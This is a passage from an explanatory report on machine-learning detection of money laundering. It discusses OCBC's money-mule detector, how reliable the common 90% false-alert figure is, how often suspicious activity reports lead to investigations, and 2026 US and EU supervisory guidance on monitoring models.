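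A month is also too short to reveal much drift. Recruiters of mules may need longer to notice that the bank is closing their accounts and to change their methods. For the December test, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on data ending eight weeks before each test week, so it was always fairly up to date. The result does not show how the detector would perform after six months without retraining.

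The measured yield could also rise over time. Analysts told the researchers that some flagged accounts had moved little money so far, but that such accounts often showed harmful activity within a few weeks. An alert that looks false in December may therefore prove correct in January, and the bank would have to update its labels to learn from the correction.

### Other banks' use of machine learning

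Many banks have kept their transaction-monitoring rules and added machine learning to them. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) draws on 63 interviews with people in banking, regulation, law enforcement and related fields, conducted between March and August 2020. Redhead found that banks commonly used supervised models to sort customers into risk groups, to test which rules produced useful alerts, and to rank alerts by their similarity to past ones. Some let the model close alerts that looked false. A smaller number used models to find suspicious behaviour directly.

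A model that ranks or closes alerts raised by rules can save work, as DNB's might, but it cannot find a launderer whom the rules never flagged. OCBC's detector can find new cases because it scores customers whether or not a rule has flagged them. But it needs far higher precision, because it searches a much larger group in which money mules are rarer.

In a 2018 industry survey that Redhead cites, 34% of financial firms were using new analytical techniques against money laundering and 35% were experimenting with them. These figures don't show how well the techniques worked. Redhead describes the evidence of benefits as promising but mostly anecdotal and hard to verify. The head of monitoring at one European firm told him that over 30% of its alerts led to a report to the authorities. That rate is high, but it was reported without the number of alerts, and the interviewee attributed it to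 frequently adjusting the system's settings. Tests of a new model should therefore compare it with well-maintained rules.

### Where the 90% false-alert figure comes from

Researchers who propose new detectors often say that over 90% of alerts from banks' rules are false. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025), for instance, contrasts a rate above 95% for rules with one below 3% for a machine-learning system. The two rates may not be comparable, since banks usually mean the share of alerts that are false, while the 3% may be the share of legitimate cases flagged. If one transaction in 1,000 is illicit and a detector flags 3% of legitimate transactions, about 97% of its alerts will be false even if it catches every crime.

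The claim usually comes from consultancies. Östman and colleagues took their range of 90 to 98% from a 2010 PwC report and a 2020 McKinsey report. Redhead draws on the same two firms, along with EY and Bain, and gives a wider range of about 70 to 95%. His interviewees most often put the share between 80 and 90%. All four firms advise banks on compliance, and none of these ranges comes with a count of alerts.

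The best figures that include the total number of alerts come from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks. According to its *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 members reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). That is one report for every 25 alerts, or 4%. The share of alerts that were false may not be exactly 96%, because one report can combine several alerts and banks also file reports after tip-offs from staff. If every report had come from three alerts, for example, 12% of alerts would have led to a report.

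Rates also vary widely by type of business and by how the alert arises.

| Source | What it measured | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---|
| EY survey, cited by Redhead | Alerts that led to a report, capital markets | 0.2% | 2018 survey |
| EY survey, cited by Redhead | Alerts that led to a report, retail banking | 14% | 2018 survey |
| Redhead | Alerts raised by bank staff that led to a report | 50–60% | Several interviewees' estimates |
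| Bank Policy Institute | Reports filed per alert | 4% | 16 million alerts, 19 banks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rule-based alerts confirmed as mules | 61% | 211 alerts, one bank |

Only 39% of the alerts from OCBC's old rules were false, far fewer than the 90% claim would suggest. Mules are probably easier to confirm than other launderers, because fraud victims report the theft and the police can follow the money. One specialist told Redhead that, by contrast, "launderers don't leave a calling card". The 89% yield is therefore a poor guide to how well a similar model would detect other kinds of laundering.

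Alerts from staff are much more reliable than alerts from software, because an employee has usually met the customer or looked at the reason for a payment before raising one.

### How many reports lead to an investigation

Official statistics seldom show what happened to individual reports. In 2017, the European Union's police agency, Europol, found that about 10% of the reports that member states received were likely to be immediately useful to investigators, according to Redhead. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study put the share at 1 to 2%.

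For the United States, the Bank Policy Institute reports that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs) at the banks that kept track. If that share held for all 640,000 reports, law enforcement followed up about 26,000 of them, or one for every 625 alerts. It inquired about 0.3% of the roughly 2.36 million customers whom the banks considered high-risk. The Institute represents banks that want lighter reporting duties, so it has an interest in showing that many reports go unused.

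The US government prefers a different measure, the share of investigations that had a related bank filing. According to FinCEN figures reported by the ABA Banking Journal, this was more than 87% for the tax agency's criminal investigations that ended in a recommendation to prosecute in the two years to 2024. For FBI investigations in fiscal year 2024, it was between 16 and 40%, depending on the crime. These percentages don't measure how many SARs were used, and the filings also include routine reports of large cash transactions. Banks filed 4.7 million SARs that year, so even if 10,000 investigations had each used a different one, that would be only 0.2% of the total.

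FinCEN has also advertised effectiveness of over 90%. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes warrantless government searches of financial records, points out that this figure is the share of surveyed law-enforcement officials who said they valued the data. It does not measure how often a report was right.

Police may leave a valid report uninvestigated because they have other priorities or too few investigators. But many reports are weak evidence of crime. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer's account published by Adams & Reese, describes numerous filings about large cash transactions or behaviour that was unusual but lawful. Banks have a reason to over-report, since regulators punish them more readily for missing a launderer than for filing an unnecessary report. Östman and colleagues add that investigators who see mostly false alerts may report a customer out of caution.

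A model trained on SARs will learn this caution. A bank could instead treat only reports that led to an inquiry as illicit cases. Those labels would be cleaner but much rarer, since at a follow-up rate of 4%, a bank with 10,000 reports a year would have only 400. The labels would also reflect police priorities at the time. The other 9,600 reports should count as unlabelled, because many may describe real crimes that nobody pursued.

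In practice, few banks could build such a data set. The American Bankers Association (ABA) says that a bank typically hears nothing after filing a report, though the association is working with the tax agency on a pilot to provide more feedback. Östman and colleagues note that even when a conviction confirms a case, the launderers may have changed their methods before the bank hears of it. Late labels are therefore a particular problem for the most reliable cases, those confirmed by a conviction.

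### What supervisors require

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their guidance on models. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends testing a model on data from a later period than its training data. Banks should then compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and watch for changes in customers, products or markets that could make it less accurate. If performance deteriorates, a bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

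A bank can usually compare a laundering model's outputs only with its own reporting decisions, so a model can pass this check just by imitating those decisions. The guidance allows the method to depend on the available data but offers no solution for missing labels.

The guidance covers statistical models and machine learning, but not generative AI or fixed rules without a statistical basis. If a US bank ran a system like OCBC's, the guidance would apply to the LightGBM model but not to the language model that explains its alerts, and probably not to the competing rules. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

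The guidance is not binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The bulletin also withdraws a 2021 statement specifically about models used against money laundering. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law.

The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published more specific draft guidelines in June 2026, which the law firm CMS summarises in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Whether people or software do the monitoring, firms would have to test it regularly and be able to explain it to supervisors. They would also have to validate any major change and document the transition. Having advanced technology would not by itself count as evidence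 that monitoring works. AMLA took comments until September and planned to issue final guidelines by the end of the year.

The draft would let software close alerts only where it finds no sign of suspicious activity or other significant risk. A bank that closes alerts this way should still have investigators check a random sample of them. Otherwise, it will train its next model on data that labels all of them legitimate.

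### Penalties for limiting alerts

Redhead reports that FinCEN fined US banks for narrowing their systems' settings to cap alerts at a level their existing staff could handle. Much of the research takes this practice for granted and sets the threshold to match the number of investigators. The fined banks missed suspicious activity that they should have reported as a result of the narrower settings. In March 2020, FinCEN penalised an individual official at U.S. Bank.

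Fraiman and Fraiman's method finds as many illicit cases as possible for a fixed number of reviews. FinCEN's position implies that a bank must also consider whether that number is large enough. It can check this through below-the-line testing, in which investigators review a sample of cases that fall just short of the threshold. If many of them turn out to be suspicious, the bank needs more investigators or a better detector. The bank would learn little from such a sample about launderers with very low scores, so it would also need some random checks.

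OCBC, which operates under Singapore's rules, also chose a threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts. Zhang and colleagues write that a lower threshold would find more mules but overwhelm the analysts. The yield at the current threshold is 89%, so the next cases in the ranking are probably worth reviewing too. The argument for extra reviews would be much weaker at a bank where only 4% of alerts lead to a report.

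According to Redhead, Singapore's regulator reported in 2018 that many firms had no schedule for reviewing their detection systems' settings. A software specialist also told him that some medium-sized firms assumed the default settings were enough. Drift affects fixed rules as well as models. For example, a fixed limit on payment size will flag more ordinary customers as prices and incomes rise.

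### What practitioners say

Östman and colleagues asked people who work against money laundering to rate the severity of seven difficulties from 0 to 5: class imbalance, scarce and unreliable labels, gradual drift, criminals who deliberately change their methods, launderers who imitate ordinary customers, the links between accounts, and privacy rules that stop banks from sharing data. The researchers do not say how many people they asked or how they chose them, so small differences between the ratings mean little. The ratings may also partly reflect conditions at the Swedish banks where most of the researchers work.

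For *Transaction monitoring in anti-money laundering* (2024), Oztas, Cetinkaya and colleagues interviewed eight specialists for a total of eight hours. The specialists complained that rules produce too many false alerts and showed growing interest in machine learning. They wanted explainable systems that adapt easily and identify new risks. El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law*, cite the interviews as evidence that replacing rules with machine learning is still more an aspiration than a reality. Eight people cannot represent the whole industry, and banks' practices may have changed since.

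The specialists also suggested graph analysis and anomaly detection to overcome the limits of rules. Graph features improved detection in tests on simulated laundering, but most anomaly detectors did worse than random flagging on the Elliptic data.
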